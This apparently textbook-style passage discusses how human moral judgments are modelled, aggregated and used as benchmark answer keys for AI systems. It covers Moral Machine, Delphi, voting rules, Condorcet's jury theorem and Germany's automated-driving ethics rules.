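Few data sets allow all four tests. A Moral Machine session has 13 randomly generated dilemmas, which may be enough to show that two players differ but not why. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project that would collect people's decisions in hundreds of dilemmas, along with questionnaires about their values and guided audio journals, to identify the procedure each person uses.

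### Learning about one person from others

Thirteen answers are also too few to estimate a player's weights precisely. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, deal with this by assuming that the members of a group resemble each other. Their model has two levels, so statisticians call it hierarchical. At the lower level, each person chooses by the same rule as in the kidney example, using weights for features such as *young*, *old* and *doctor*. At the upper level, each person's weights come from a bell-shaped distribution for their group:

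wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

Here wᵢ is person i's list of weights and w_g is the group's average. Σ_g describes how much members differ on each weight and which weights vary together. If people who value infants highly usually value pregnant women highly too, a player's choices about infants help predict their choices about pregnant women.

A computer estimates both levels at once. The method is Bayesian, meaning that it starts with an expectation about each person, which here comes from the group, and revises it as that person's answers come in. For a single weight, the result is approximately

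estimate = group average + s × (own estimate − group average), where s = τ² / (τ² + e²)

A person's own estimate is the estimate of the weight based only on that person's answers. The standard error of that estimate is e, which shrinks as the person answers more questions, and τ is the standard deviation of the weight across people.

Suppose the weight for each dependent averages 0.4 in some group, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Vera's own answers suggest a weight of 1.0. Walt's suggest −0.4, perhaps because he thinks that patients who live alone have nobody else to look out for them. After 8 answers e is 0.4, and it halves each time the number of answers quadruples. (All these numbers are invented.)

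| Answers | s | Estimate for Vera | Estimate for Walt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 128 | 0.8 | 0.88 | −0.24 |

This pull toward the group usually improves the estimates, because most people who look extreme after eight answers are less extreme than they look. But if Walt really holds the view that his eight answers suggest, the model wrongly predicts that he will favor patients with dependents, when he would favor those without.

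To test their hierarchical model, Kim and colleagues took the first 13 answers of 10,000 Moral Machine players. They drew groups of 4 to 128 players, fitted the model to eight answers from each player, and predicted the other five. The hierarchical model predicted better than models that gave everyone the same weights and a model that fitted each player separately. Its accuracy kept rising as the groups grew, while the separate models did not improve because each used only one player's answers.

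Average accuracy can rise even if the model misrepresents people like Walt, because there are few of them. Researchers could check for this by reporting accuracy separately for players who had answered enough questions to show that their weights really were unusual. The danger is greatest in a group that mostly agrees. If the group were instead split into two equal camps with weights of +1 and −1, the standard deviation would be 1 and s after eight answers would be 0.86, so the model would hardly pull anyone toward the average of zero.

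Response times might also help. In 22,451 judgments by American players, Kim and colleagues found that people took longer over dilemmas where the model gave a probability near one half. They suggest using response times as extra evidence about the weights. If Walt quickly rejected several patients with dependents, that would be better evidence of an unusual view than if he had hesitated each time.

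The same pull affects a model's use as a check on error. If the hospital had only a few of the surgeon's choices on record, it might fit his program partly to his colleagues' choices. When the program disagreed with him, he might have made a mistake or just think differently from his colleagues.

### Differences between countries

In *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and others compared players in different countries. They measured the preference for sparing the young, for example, as the probability that players spared a young character minus the probability that they spared an old one, averaged over the other details of the dilemmas. The worldwide figure was 0.49, so players choosing between young and old spared the young about three times in four. Players also strongly preferred to save humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

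Awad and his coauthors then described each of 130 countries by nine such differences and used a clustering program to group countries with similar profiles. They identified three clusters:

- The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe.
- The Eastern cluster included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Its players had a weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern cluster included much of Latin America, as well as France and some places with French ties. Its players had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

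The players had chosen to visit a website, and many were young, male and college-educated. If the game attracted students in one country and a wider public in another, the two countries' results could differ even if their populations thought alike. A huge sample doesn't solve this problem, because adding players of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but no more representative.

The clusters also group national averages, so they are weak evidence about any one person. A Brazilian player may be closer to the Japanese average than to the Brazilian one. A clustering program will sort countries into groups whether or not there are sharp boundaries between them, and researchers have to decide how many groups to report.

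### How firm the disagreements are

Moral Machine players never learn how confident other players were. A close split could therefore mean that two camps held firm, opposing views or that nearly everyone was unsure. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) measured both the split and the confidence in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*. They used 135 stories from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In one, the writer had not told a partner about being a millionaire.

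Other users had left 54,827 verdicts on these stories. Chen and colleagues defined a story's *controversy* as the share of verdicts on the less popular side. They defined *group certainty* as the share of each side's comments that a language model rated as sounding certain. They had checked the model's ratings against experts' ratings.

In their experiment, 2,159 people each judged two stories and rated their own confidence. They then saw the controversy figure, the certainty figures, both, or neither, depending on their group, and judged the story again. Nobody saw any arguments. A judgment counted as weakened if the person changed their verdict or became less confident in it, and as strengthened if they kept their verdict and became more confident.

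| Information shown | Weakened | Strengthened, among those not already at maximum confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Certainty | 10.6% | 25.6% |
| Controversy | 15.9% | 25.9% |
| Both | 12.1% | 20.9% |

Among people who saw only the controversy figure, those who learned that they were in the minority weakened their verdicts 27.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. So a percentage alone is enough to make at least some people weaken their verdicts. Researchers who let participants see each other's verdicts may therefore record more agreement than they otherwise would.

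Chen and colleagues suggest that confidence among like-minded people may help a minority resist pressure from the majority. Their results support this only weakly. Among people in the minority who saw both figures, 18.1% weakened when their own side was at least as certain as the other, compared with 20.3% when it was less certain, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Age, sex and nationality barely helped predict whose judgments would weaken. For new cases, the basic model gave a typical probability of about 0.730 to the actual outcome. Adding age, sex or a grouped version of nationality raised this by less than 0.001 in each case. Adding answers to a questionnaire about how people make decisions, such as whether they rely on others' advice, raised it by about 0.005. In the final model, men's judgments had 29% higher odds of weakening than women's, a statistically significant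 difference, yet knowing a person's sex hardly improved the predictions. These figures concern changes in a judgment, and demographic variables might be better at predicting people's initial verdicts.

### Modeling individual annotators

Knowing which individual is answering can help much more. *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026) used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labeled for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. For each concern, an annotator could mark a virtue, the corresponding vice, or neither. Most tweets had three or four annotators, who often disagreed. Researchers usually combine such labels into one "true" label per tweet and discard the disagreement.

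Ren and colleagues instead predicted each annotator's own labels, using a language model called BERT. They compared three versions:

| What the model has for each annotator | Score on individual labels |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.6 |
| Three numbers for each concern, for how readily the annotator gives each label | 66.8 |
| A full set of weights on features of the text | 72.8 |

The F1 score is 100 only if a model finds every instance of a label and never applies the label wrongly. The improvement from the top row to the bottom was largest for authority and purity and smallest for fairness. Many of the disagreements must have followed a pattern, because information about the annotators could not have improved the predictions if the disagreements had been pure noise.

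Some of that pattern may have little to do with moral views. When Ren and colleagues replaced the three learned numbers with simple counts of how often each annotator used each label, the model did about as well. An annotator who rarely finds a moral concern in a tweet may just want clearer evidence before labeling one. That can't fully explain the pattern, since two annotators who had seen similar tweets leaned the same way on care but opposite ways on fairness. Even so, the annotators were labeling what a tweet expressed, not judging whether anyone had acted wrongly, so two of them could read a sarcastic tweet differently and still agree on every moral question.

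The version that best predicted individual labels was the worst at predicting the combined ones, so researchers can't judge how well a model represents individuals by how well it predicts combined labels. The result doesn't show that an accurate model of individuals must give a bad combined label. Ren and colleagues got a single label by averaging this version's predictions for all 23 annotators, including those who had never seen tweets on that topic, and some of those predictions were presumably poor guesses.

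### What an average leaves out

Averaging can erase a disagreement even when the model of each person is perfect. Suppose half of a population wants driverless cars to protect passengers, and gives being a passenger a weight of +1. The other half wants them to protect pedestrians, and gives it −1. The average weight is zero, so whether someone is a passenger has no effect on the average model's judgments, even though it matters to everyone in the population.

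Suppose everyone also gives a weight of 0.1 to being an athlete. If a car must hit either its passenger or a pedestrian, and only one of them is an athlete, the average model will always save the athlete, even though nobody would decide on that basis. The model would still look accurate to anyone who checked only vote totals, because it predicts a nearly even split and people do split nearly evenly.

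### A majority cycle

An alternative is to let people, or models of them, vote on each case. Suppose that on a committee of three, Ana decides only by life years, Ben only by time on the waiting list, and Cal only by dependents.

| Patient | Life years gained | Years waited | Dependents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal sit on a committee that must give a kidney to one of three patients, A, B or C. Ana and Cal prefer A to B, Ana and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cal prefer C to A. Each member's preferences are consistent, but the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a single surgeon who made these three choices would be contradicting himself. If the committee compares two patients and then compares the winner with the third, the patient who enters last always gets the kidney, so whoever sets the order of the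 votes can decide the result.

Averaging avoids cycles because it gives each patient a single score. Suppose Ana gives 0.2 to each life year, Ben 0.5 to each year of waiting, and Cal 1 to each dependent. If we add up their scores for each patient, all three patients tie at 4.5. Dividing by three to get the average wouldn't change the order. If Ana's weight were 0.4 instead, the totals would be 7.5 for A, 6.5 for B and 5.5 for C, so A would win. Ana would still rank the patients in the same order, so none of the votes would change.

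So averaging takes account of how large each person's weights are, and voting doesn't. This would be an advantage if larger weights meant that people cared more, but Ana's weight may be larger only because she has fewer lapses, since erratic people tend to get small fitted weights. Researchers can rescale everyone's weights, as Boerstler and colleagues did, but that means deciding that a view shouldn't count for more when someone holds it more strongly.

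### A voting system that averages

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built a system from 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 Moral Machine players. It has four steps:

1. Collect choices from each player.
2. Fit a set of weights to each player's choices.
3. Average all the players' weights.
4. When a dilemma arises, use the average weights to predict how people would rank the options, then apply a voting rule to those rankings.

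Noothigattu and colleagues average the models' weights before voting because polling 1.3 million models would take too long when a car is about to crash. But after the averaging, the vote makes no difference. The average weights give each option one score, and the system generates its imaginary voters' rankings by adding random variation to those scores. These voters differ only by chance, so random variation has replaced the real differences in weights. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the option with the highest score then wins, or at least ties, under any voting rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalizes an option for gaining support.

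In practice, averaging seemed to change few decisions. Noothigattu and colleagues compared their system with a vote among the individual players' models on 3,000 test dilemmas. The vote used the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option ranked below it. With two options, this is the same as a majority vote. The two methods picked the same option 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% of the time with ten.

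Those figures offer limited reassurance. Almost any method would give the same answer to many randomly generated dilemmas, so the 1.8% on which the methods disagree may include the hardest ones. The comparison also took the individual models as given, though each estimated 23 weights from about 14 choices. In a simulation with 20 voters and ten features, models picked the correct group winner 84.3% of the time when fitted to 30 choices per voter and 92.4% of the time when fitted to 100.

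### How often a minority gets its way

Agreement with a majority vote may not be the right test, because the majority could win every time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does to a minority. It imagines a population of two groups, with the same weights for everyone in a group. Both groups' weights have the same overall size, and the pairs of options favor no feature over another. This table applies the paper's model to a minority of 30% and gives the share of disputed pairs on which the minority gets its way.

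| Share of pairs on which the groups agree | Average the weights | Vote on each pair | Follow one randomly chosen person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 28% | 0% | 30% |
| Half | 26% | 0% | 30% |
| One-sixth | 13% | 0% | 30% |

Feffer and colleagues object that averaging gives the minority less than its share, and that the shortfall grows as the groups disagree more. But the minority still does far better than it would if people voted on each pair, because it would lose every vote.

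The minority keeps this advantage only if everyone reports their weights honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its weights to make the average exactly what it wants, whatever weights the minority reports. If the two groups reach a point where neither can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. Using the median of each weight instead of the average would remove the incentive to exaggerate in their model, but the majority would then win every dispute even if everyone was honest.

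If each decision follows the view of a randomly chosen person, a minority gets its exact share of decisions on average, and nobody gains by lying. Economists have objected that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person chosen. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) presents voting rules that aim to give minorities their share across a whole sequence of decisions without a lottery. Roughly, if 30% of voters always agree with each other, at least 30% of the decisions should go their way.

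They tested these rules on the Moral Machine data by fitting a model to each country's answers and giving each model a vote. They compared the rules with a single model fitted to equal numbers of answers from every country. Unless the countries already had very similar preferences, the voting rules distributed the decisions much more evenly among them. But each country's model combines the answers of all its players, so a minority within a country could still lose every time.

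### Fair to the people consulted, or to the patients

Data about people's judgments can't settle which of these methods a hospital should use. The choice depends on normative questions, including whether strong preferences should count for more than weak ones and whether each country or each player should have an equal say. The answers don't depend on whether the majority is usually right.

The methods also differ in whom they treat fairly. Chandak and colleagues measure fairness by how many decisions each voter supports, which makes sense for parties in a coalition government, one of their examples. But suppose two kidney patients, alike in every relevant respect, compete against similar rivals in different weeks. Under a proportional rule, one might get a kidney and the other not, because a group of voters had lost several earlier decisions and was due to win one. The patient who missed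 out could reasonably say that the voters' record had nothing to do with him. A fixed set of average weights would treat both patients the same, though it might never reflect what a minority of the voters believes.

A proportional rule also gives prejudices a share of the decisions. If 30% of the voters always chose white patients over black ones, they would decide some of the cases. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's plan would let a hospital remove race from each voter's model before combining the models, if the voters themselves say that race shouldn't count. If some voters sincerely say that it should, the hospital has to decide whether to overrule them, whichever method it uses to count votes.

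## Using human judgments as the answer key

A hospital can use its committee's combined verdicts to decide who gets a kidney, or to grade other decision-makers, such as a new surgeon or a computer program, by counting how often their choices match the committee's. When used for grading, the verdicts form a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with answers that researchers treat as correct. To build one, researchers choose the cases, find people to judge them (called annotators), settle their disagreements, and decide what counts as a matching answer. The meaning of a high score depends on all of these choices.

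### How Delphi scored 92.8%

Delphi, the program that gives verdicts on everyday situations, learned from a collection of 1.7 million verdicts called the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues built it by merging existing collections and multiplying the examples automatically, rather than collecting a new human verdict for each. For instance, the rule "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" also produced the statement that doing so is rude, which Delphi had to learn to reject. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that many of the situations came from Reddit, especially from the forum where Chen and colleagues found their stories about everyday conflicts.

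Some of the answers aren't moral judgments. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral.

Each situation had one of three labels: good, bad, or up to the individual. For automatic scoring, Jiang and colleagues merged "good" with "up to the individual", so a program lost no points for calling an act good when annotators had labeled it up to the individual. The 92.8% comes from a different test, on 1,000 cases that Delphi had not been trained on. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of Delphi's answers was plausible, and the majority decided. This test is easier than it sounds, because people may find an answer plausible that they wouldn't be inclined to give themselves.

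Many of the cases were probably easy or very similar, since Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the examples. GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with some, so much of its shortfall came from having no examples of the kind of answer expected. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 79.5% without examples. It was the newest model in the comparison, so the results don't show how Delphi would rank against current systems.

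### Verdicts and reports of verdicts

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the preprint on Delphi, says that the model "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time. The 2025 journal article more accurately describes the same figure as a match with the crowdworkers' labels. In the article, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts people's judgments rather than moral truth and is not ready to guide anyone's daily decisions. Yet they also take other models' lower scores as evidence of a limited moral sense, which follows only if agreeing with these crowdworkers is a sign of moral sense.

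Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi can't be merely descriptive, because giving a moral judgment already tells people what they ought to do. They are right about an output such as "it's wrong", which reads as a verdict, and the public sent the online version of Delphi over four million queries. But their argument doesn't cover a program that outputs "about 70% of these annotators would call this wrong", which is a descriptive claim even if some users treat it as advice.

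### Whose judgments Delphi reproduces

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested Delphi with questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's moral outlook. Delphi's answers ranked personal freedom and rights above religious and communal duties, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. Its answers agreed with every statement used to test for the belief that everyone's welfare counts equally, and with none that allowed harming someone for a greater good. Earlier surveys had linked most of these priorities to being young, highly educated or liberal, and such people are overrepresented on Mechanical Turk, the website where researchers had recruited the annotators.

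The evidence for this link is indirect, because Fraser and colleagues had no record of the annotators' politics. Delphi also sometimes differed from people who put individual rights first. They tend not to condemn odd acts that harm nobody, but Delphi condemned all five that Fraser and colleagues tried, including a family eating their dog after a car had killed it. It also outputs "wrong" for putting ketchup on a Caesar salad.

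A benchmark with one answer per case hides disagreement among the annotators. An early version of Delphi responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", and a later one with "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll that Fraser and colleagues cite, 59% of Americans said abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% said it should be illegal, so either answer from Delphi omits the views of tens of millions of people.

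Annotators' verdicts also can't reveal a prejudice that most annotators share. To look for prejudice in Delphi, Jiang and colleagues therefore used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as the standard. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as a bias. Delphi's answers disagreed with 1.3% of the statements overall and about 6% of those about groups defined by wealth or class. When the statements said that people "should have" each right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Some of the original errors may therefore have been answers about which rights people have in practice.

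### When better judgment lowers the score

Suppose a benchmark has 100 cases with yes-or-no answers, and the majority of annotators is wrong on 10 of them. This table compares four programs.

| Program | Matches the answer key | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Always copies the majority | 100 | 90 |
| Corrects half of the majority's mistakes | 95 | 95 |
| Is always right | 90 | 100 |
| Copies the majority, but slips on 10 cases the majority got right | 90 | 80 |

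When the majority's judgments are the answer key, a program that improves from copying the majority to judging perfectly loses ten points. It then has the same score as a program that makes 20 mistakes.

Low scores are still informative. A program that matches this key on only 60 cases can be right on at most 70, even if its 40 disagreements include all ten of the majority's mistakes. But if one program scores 93 and another scores 96, the second may have better judgment or may just reproduce more of the majority's mistakes. Researchers can't tell which without knowing where the majority was wrong, and if they knew that, they would have corrected the key.

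Jiang and colleagues tried to improve Delphi by combining its answers with ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative cases collected from the public website and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. The scores don't show how much of that fall came from new mistakes and how much from cases where the rules were right and the annotators were wrong.

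### Condorcet's jury theorem

Talat and colleagues recall a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess came very close. They call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because anyone can weigh an ox but nobody can look up the answer to a moral question. Their argument doesn't distinguish between moral questions having no right answers and having right answers that nobody can look up. If there are no right answers, a majority can't find them, but if there are, the majority's verdict might still be good evidence of what they are.

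The best argument that it would be comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of judges, n, vote on a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, so one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

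where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of n. With three judges who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.166 and exactly two with probability 0.408, which adds up to 0.57. The gain is small for three judges but large for a crowd.

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 45% of the time |
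|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

A majority can be far more reliable than its members, but only if they are right more often than not. If they are usually wrong, adding more of them makes the majority less reliable. Talat and colleagues give examples where most people seem likely to have been wrong, such as nineteenth-century defenses of slavery and the hostility to Roma people that most of the population shares in some parts of Europe. We can check a crowd's guesses about an ox's weight by weighing the ox, but we can't check how reliable moral judges are without already having a list of right answers.

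The theorem also fails if the judges share a bias. In an invented example, each judge is right 60% of the time on four-fifths of the cases but, because of a common prejudice, only 35% of the time on the rest. Each judge is still right 55% of the time overall. But a majority of 101 judges is right on about 98% of the first group of cases and almost none of the second. That comes to 78% overall, instead of the 84% it would reach if the judges' errors were independent. Adding more judges can raise this to 80% at most, because extra judges with the same prejudice can't outvote it.

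Dropping close votes, which researchers often do in the hope of keeping only the clear cases, would make the answer key worse in this example. The typical vote is 60 to 40 for the right answer on ordinary cases, and 65 to 35 for the wrong answer on cases where the judges are prejudiced. If researchers keep only cases where more than 60% of judges agree, they discard about half of the ordinary cases but only a seventh of those where the judges are prejudiced, and the majority is right on just 70% of the remaining cases.

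Delphi's annotators were similar in education, race and nationality, and they read the same short descriptions, so they probably made many of the same mistakes. A more varied group would help correct prejudices specific to one class or country, but not those that nearly everyone shares.

### Grading the factors or the reasons

Researchers can also grade a program on how its verdicts change from case to case. For *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues collected 62 moral dilemmas from four papers in which psychologists had varied some factor, such as whether the victim would have died anyway. (They also collected 144 stories about what caused an event.) They asked 25 people whether the act in each dilemma was permissible. If between 40% and 60% said yes, Nie and colleagues classed the dilemma as ambiguous.

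They call a program's score on these stories "agreement" rather than "accuracy" to avoid implying that a higher score is better. GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the moral dilemmas and Delphi on 22.6%. These scores are far below 92.8%, but the dilemmas were much harder, and 29 of the 62 were ambiguous. A program that called every dilemma ambiguous would have scored 46.8%, more than GPT-4.

The effect of each factor is the more useful measure. Nie and colleagues calculated it in the same way as the Moral Machine players' preference for sparing the young. If, for example, people allowed 60% of harms that would have happened anyway and 45% of harms that were avoidable, inevitability would have an effect of +15 percentage points. Researchers can calculate the same effect for a program and compare the two. People in the study were more willing to accept harm as a side effect than as a means,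 but none of the language models clearly showed this difference. People also found an act more acceptable when it saved the agent's own life as well as others', whereas several models showed the opposite tendency. Nie and colleagues suggest that we may prefer models to be less self-interested than people, in which case a mismatch would be welcome.

These estimates are rough because the stories with avoidable harm also differ in other ways from those with inevitable harm, and 62 stories are too few to average out those differences.

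MoReBench, a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and others, uses another kind of answer key. According to *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it scores a model's reasoning process against experts' criteria. In a case about who should get a kidney, the criteria might include noticing that one patient has waited much longer, or not assuming that a former drinker will neglect the kidney. Two surgeons who chose different patients could both get full marks under these criteria.

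| Answer key | What a high score means | Whose authority it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Majority verdicts, as for Delphi | The program gives the verdicts that most annotators gave | The annotators, as a group |
| Effects of factors, as in MoCa | The same factors move the program and people, by similar amounts | Psychologists, for the choice of factors, and their participants, for the size of each effect |
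| Expert criteria, as in MoReBench | The program's reasoning contains what experts look for | The experts who wrote the criteria |

For someone who wants a program to stand in for human participants, the most useful answer key is how each factor, such as physical contact, changes people's judgments. This key tests whether the program would respond as people do to a new case, but it is a poor guide to which judgments are correct. If physical contact makes people judge a push too harshly, as Greene argues, a program would have to make the same mistake to score well.

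With expert criteria, a dissenting verdict can get credit for good reasons, even if a majority key would mark it wrong. But experts share weaknesses too. The order in which cases are presented affects even ethics professors' judgments, so the criteria experts write may depend on which cases they have just read. A program might also list every consideration the experts want but reach its verdict in some other way. Similarly, Wu and Dreher found that models could match people's verdicts while attributing different motives.

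### Where language models depart from people

More recent studies have tested language models on cases where people waver or disagree. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) uses dilemmas in which someone has a good reason to break a moral rule, for example by killing a gang's leader to save hostages. With a language model's help, Sauter and Schirmer wrote up to three variations of each dilemma. One spelled out the harm that breaking the rule would prevent, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with family. They put the dilemmas to 22 models, and 132 people judged a sample of 20.

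Most of the variations made the models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. People shifted by similar amounts: 12.2 points for family, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for spelling out the harm. But spelling out the harm, which had the smallest effect on people, had the largest effect on most models.

A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas also poorly predicted whether its verdicts would shift where people's did. The best-matching models from six developers agreed with people on 35% to 65% of the originals. GPT-4o-Mini agreed most often and OpenHermes least, yet OpenHermes's shifts matched people's more closely for two of the three variations. The correlations behind this comparison are imprecise because there were only 20 dilemmas, and many could be due to chance.

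Zhang and colleagues studied how models judge a person who has done both good and bad things. They asked ten recent models which of two people was morally better, first with one act per person and then with two. From the models' choices they calculated Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rank players by wins and losses. The sum of two acts' separate ratings explained 73% of the variation in the ratings of people who had done both. The remaining variation followed a pattern in which an extreme good act counted for more than its own rating implied. People with one heroic act and one minor wrong, such as saving a stranger from a fire and punching a friend, were rated an average of 35 points higher than people with two small good deeds, although the totals for their separate acts were almost equal. This is a mild preference, since a 35-point lead means winning about 55% of direct comparisons.

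Twenty-five human participants made some of the same comparisons as the models. When one person's acts were clearly better, 91.2% of the participants' choices matched the models' favorite. For five comparisons between a flawed hero and someone with two small good deeds, only 62.4% did, while all ten models had the same favorite each time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are more uniform than people. This is partly due to their method, since a model's rating combines many choices and hides any inconsistency among them, whereas each participant chose once. On each of the five comparisons, a majority of participants still agreed with the models. A benchmark based on majority verdicts would therefore give the models a perfect score on these comparisons, even though more than a third of the human choices went the other way.

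There is some evidence that models exaggerate human tendencies. Sauter and Schirmer cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) as finding that language models amplify human cognitive biases, including omission bias. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) report a similar result for judgments about people who use statistics.

Their test uses a man and a woman who work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the man is the doctor, and that 30% of doctors but only 1% of nurses perform surgery. (The numbers are invented.) If we learn that the man recently performed surgery, the probability that he is the doctor is

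(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.01) = 0.978

If we learn instead that the woman performed surgery, the same calculation gives 0.952 for her. The small difference comes from the base rate, since more doctors are men in this example. In a 2019 study by Cao and others, people reasoned roughly this way but condemned someone else who did so as unintelligent, immoral and often sexist. Vitali and Banaji found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same to a greater extent. Both are older models, and newer ones may behave differently.

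Whether the condemnation is an error depends on the reason for it. Someone who accepts the arithmetic might still think it unfair to judge an individual by the average for their sex, but then they should object to their own answer too.

### Checking people with a model that shares their biases

A model that exaggerates a human bias would be a bad check on that bias. Suppose a manager is about to reprimand an employee for citing an accurate base rate, but would decide against it after a night's sleep. If she consults a model that condemns people who do this more readily than she does, it will probably support the reprimand.

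Consulting several models may not help much, because Condorcet's jury theorem assumes independent judges, and ten models that all favor the flawed hero are not independent. Zhang and colleagues found that the models even tended to depart from simple addition on the same people, with an average correlation of 0.565 between models. A user who saw all ten agree could easily think a close question was settled.

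Models may be more useful for finding the factors in a case than for judging it. After seeing a few examples, one of the older models that Nie and colleagues tested could identify the moral factors in a story 70.9% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing between two options. Sauter and Schirmer had a model write variations of their dilemmas and then checked them by hand. The manager could likewise ask a model to rewrite her case so that the employee cites an equally accurate base rate about age instead of sex, or so that the employee is a friend. If her verdict changes, she can decide whether the difference matters to her. She doesn't need the model's verdict or an answer key, although the model's biases could still affect which variations it offers.

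## From what people judge to what is right

Someone who uses people's verdicts as an answer key, or to decide who gets a kidney, can easily slip into this argument:

1. Rested, informed and attentive people judge that X is wrong.
2. So X is wrong.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the first line. That line is a descriptive claim, and a larger survey or a more accurate model would only give a better descriptive claim. The philosopher David Hume complained about such steps in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). The moralists he read would write about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then switch to what ought to be the case without explaining the change.

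Hume's complaint allows facts about people's judgments to support a conclusion about what is right, provided a further premise connects the two. One such premise is that whatever educated people with plenty of time to think judge wrong is wrong, but such people once defended slavery. Philosophers have offered four more plausible premises. Considered judgments may be evidence of what is right, or they may have democratic authority over public policy. Rightness may consist in what suitably placed people would judge. Or people's judgments may be the best starting point available. The choice of premise matters when experts and the public disagree, as they seem to about self-driving cars in Germany.

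### The German rule on victims' ages

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed fourteen experts, led by a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. They included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a bishop, and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) issued 20 rules. Under rule 9, a car that can't avoid an accident must not choose between people by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist on the commission, told his university, TUM, in the interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving* that a choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person can't be based on such characteristics because human dignity is inviolable.

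Moral Machine players did choose by age, sparing the young about three-quarters of the time. In *Computational ethics*, Awad and colleagues use the German case to ask whose values should be built into a machine when experts and the public disagree.

The commission relied partly on a 2006 ruling about the Aviation Security Act, which would have let the military shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The Constitutional Court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others treats them as mere instruments. The commission likewise refused to let a car sacrifice one person to save several. But in rule 9 it also says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. When engineers write the program, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers everyone's risk equally, it was in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. The commission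 compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects everyone in advance but harms a few.

A rule that spares the young raises the risk for older people, but it may still pass this test, because everyone who lives long enough is first young and then old. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each person has a 5 in 100,000 chance of dying in such a crash before the age of 60 and the same chance afterwards, and that favoring the young would change these to 3 and 7. Someone who lived under the rule from birth would face the same total risk and might well prefer the rule, since a person who dies at 30 loses more years of life than one who dies at 75. The philosopher Norman Daniels has defended similar reasoning about health care for different age groups. People who are already 60 when the rule begins get only the extra risk, so they have a fair complaint. Still, the commission's argument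 about equal risk counts less clearly against using age than against using gender, so its ban on using age depends more on the appeal to dignity.

### Judgments as evidence

W. D. Ross defended the first premise in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He held that the moral convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people are the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. A scientist can discard an observation that conflicts with many others, but she can't do science without any observations.

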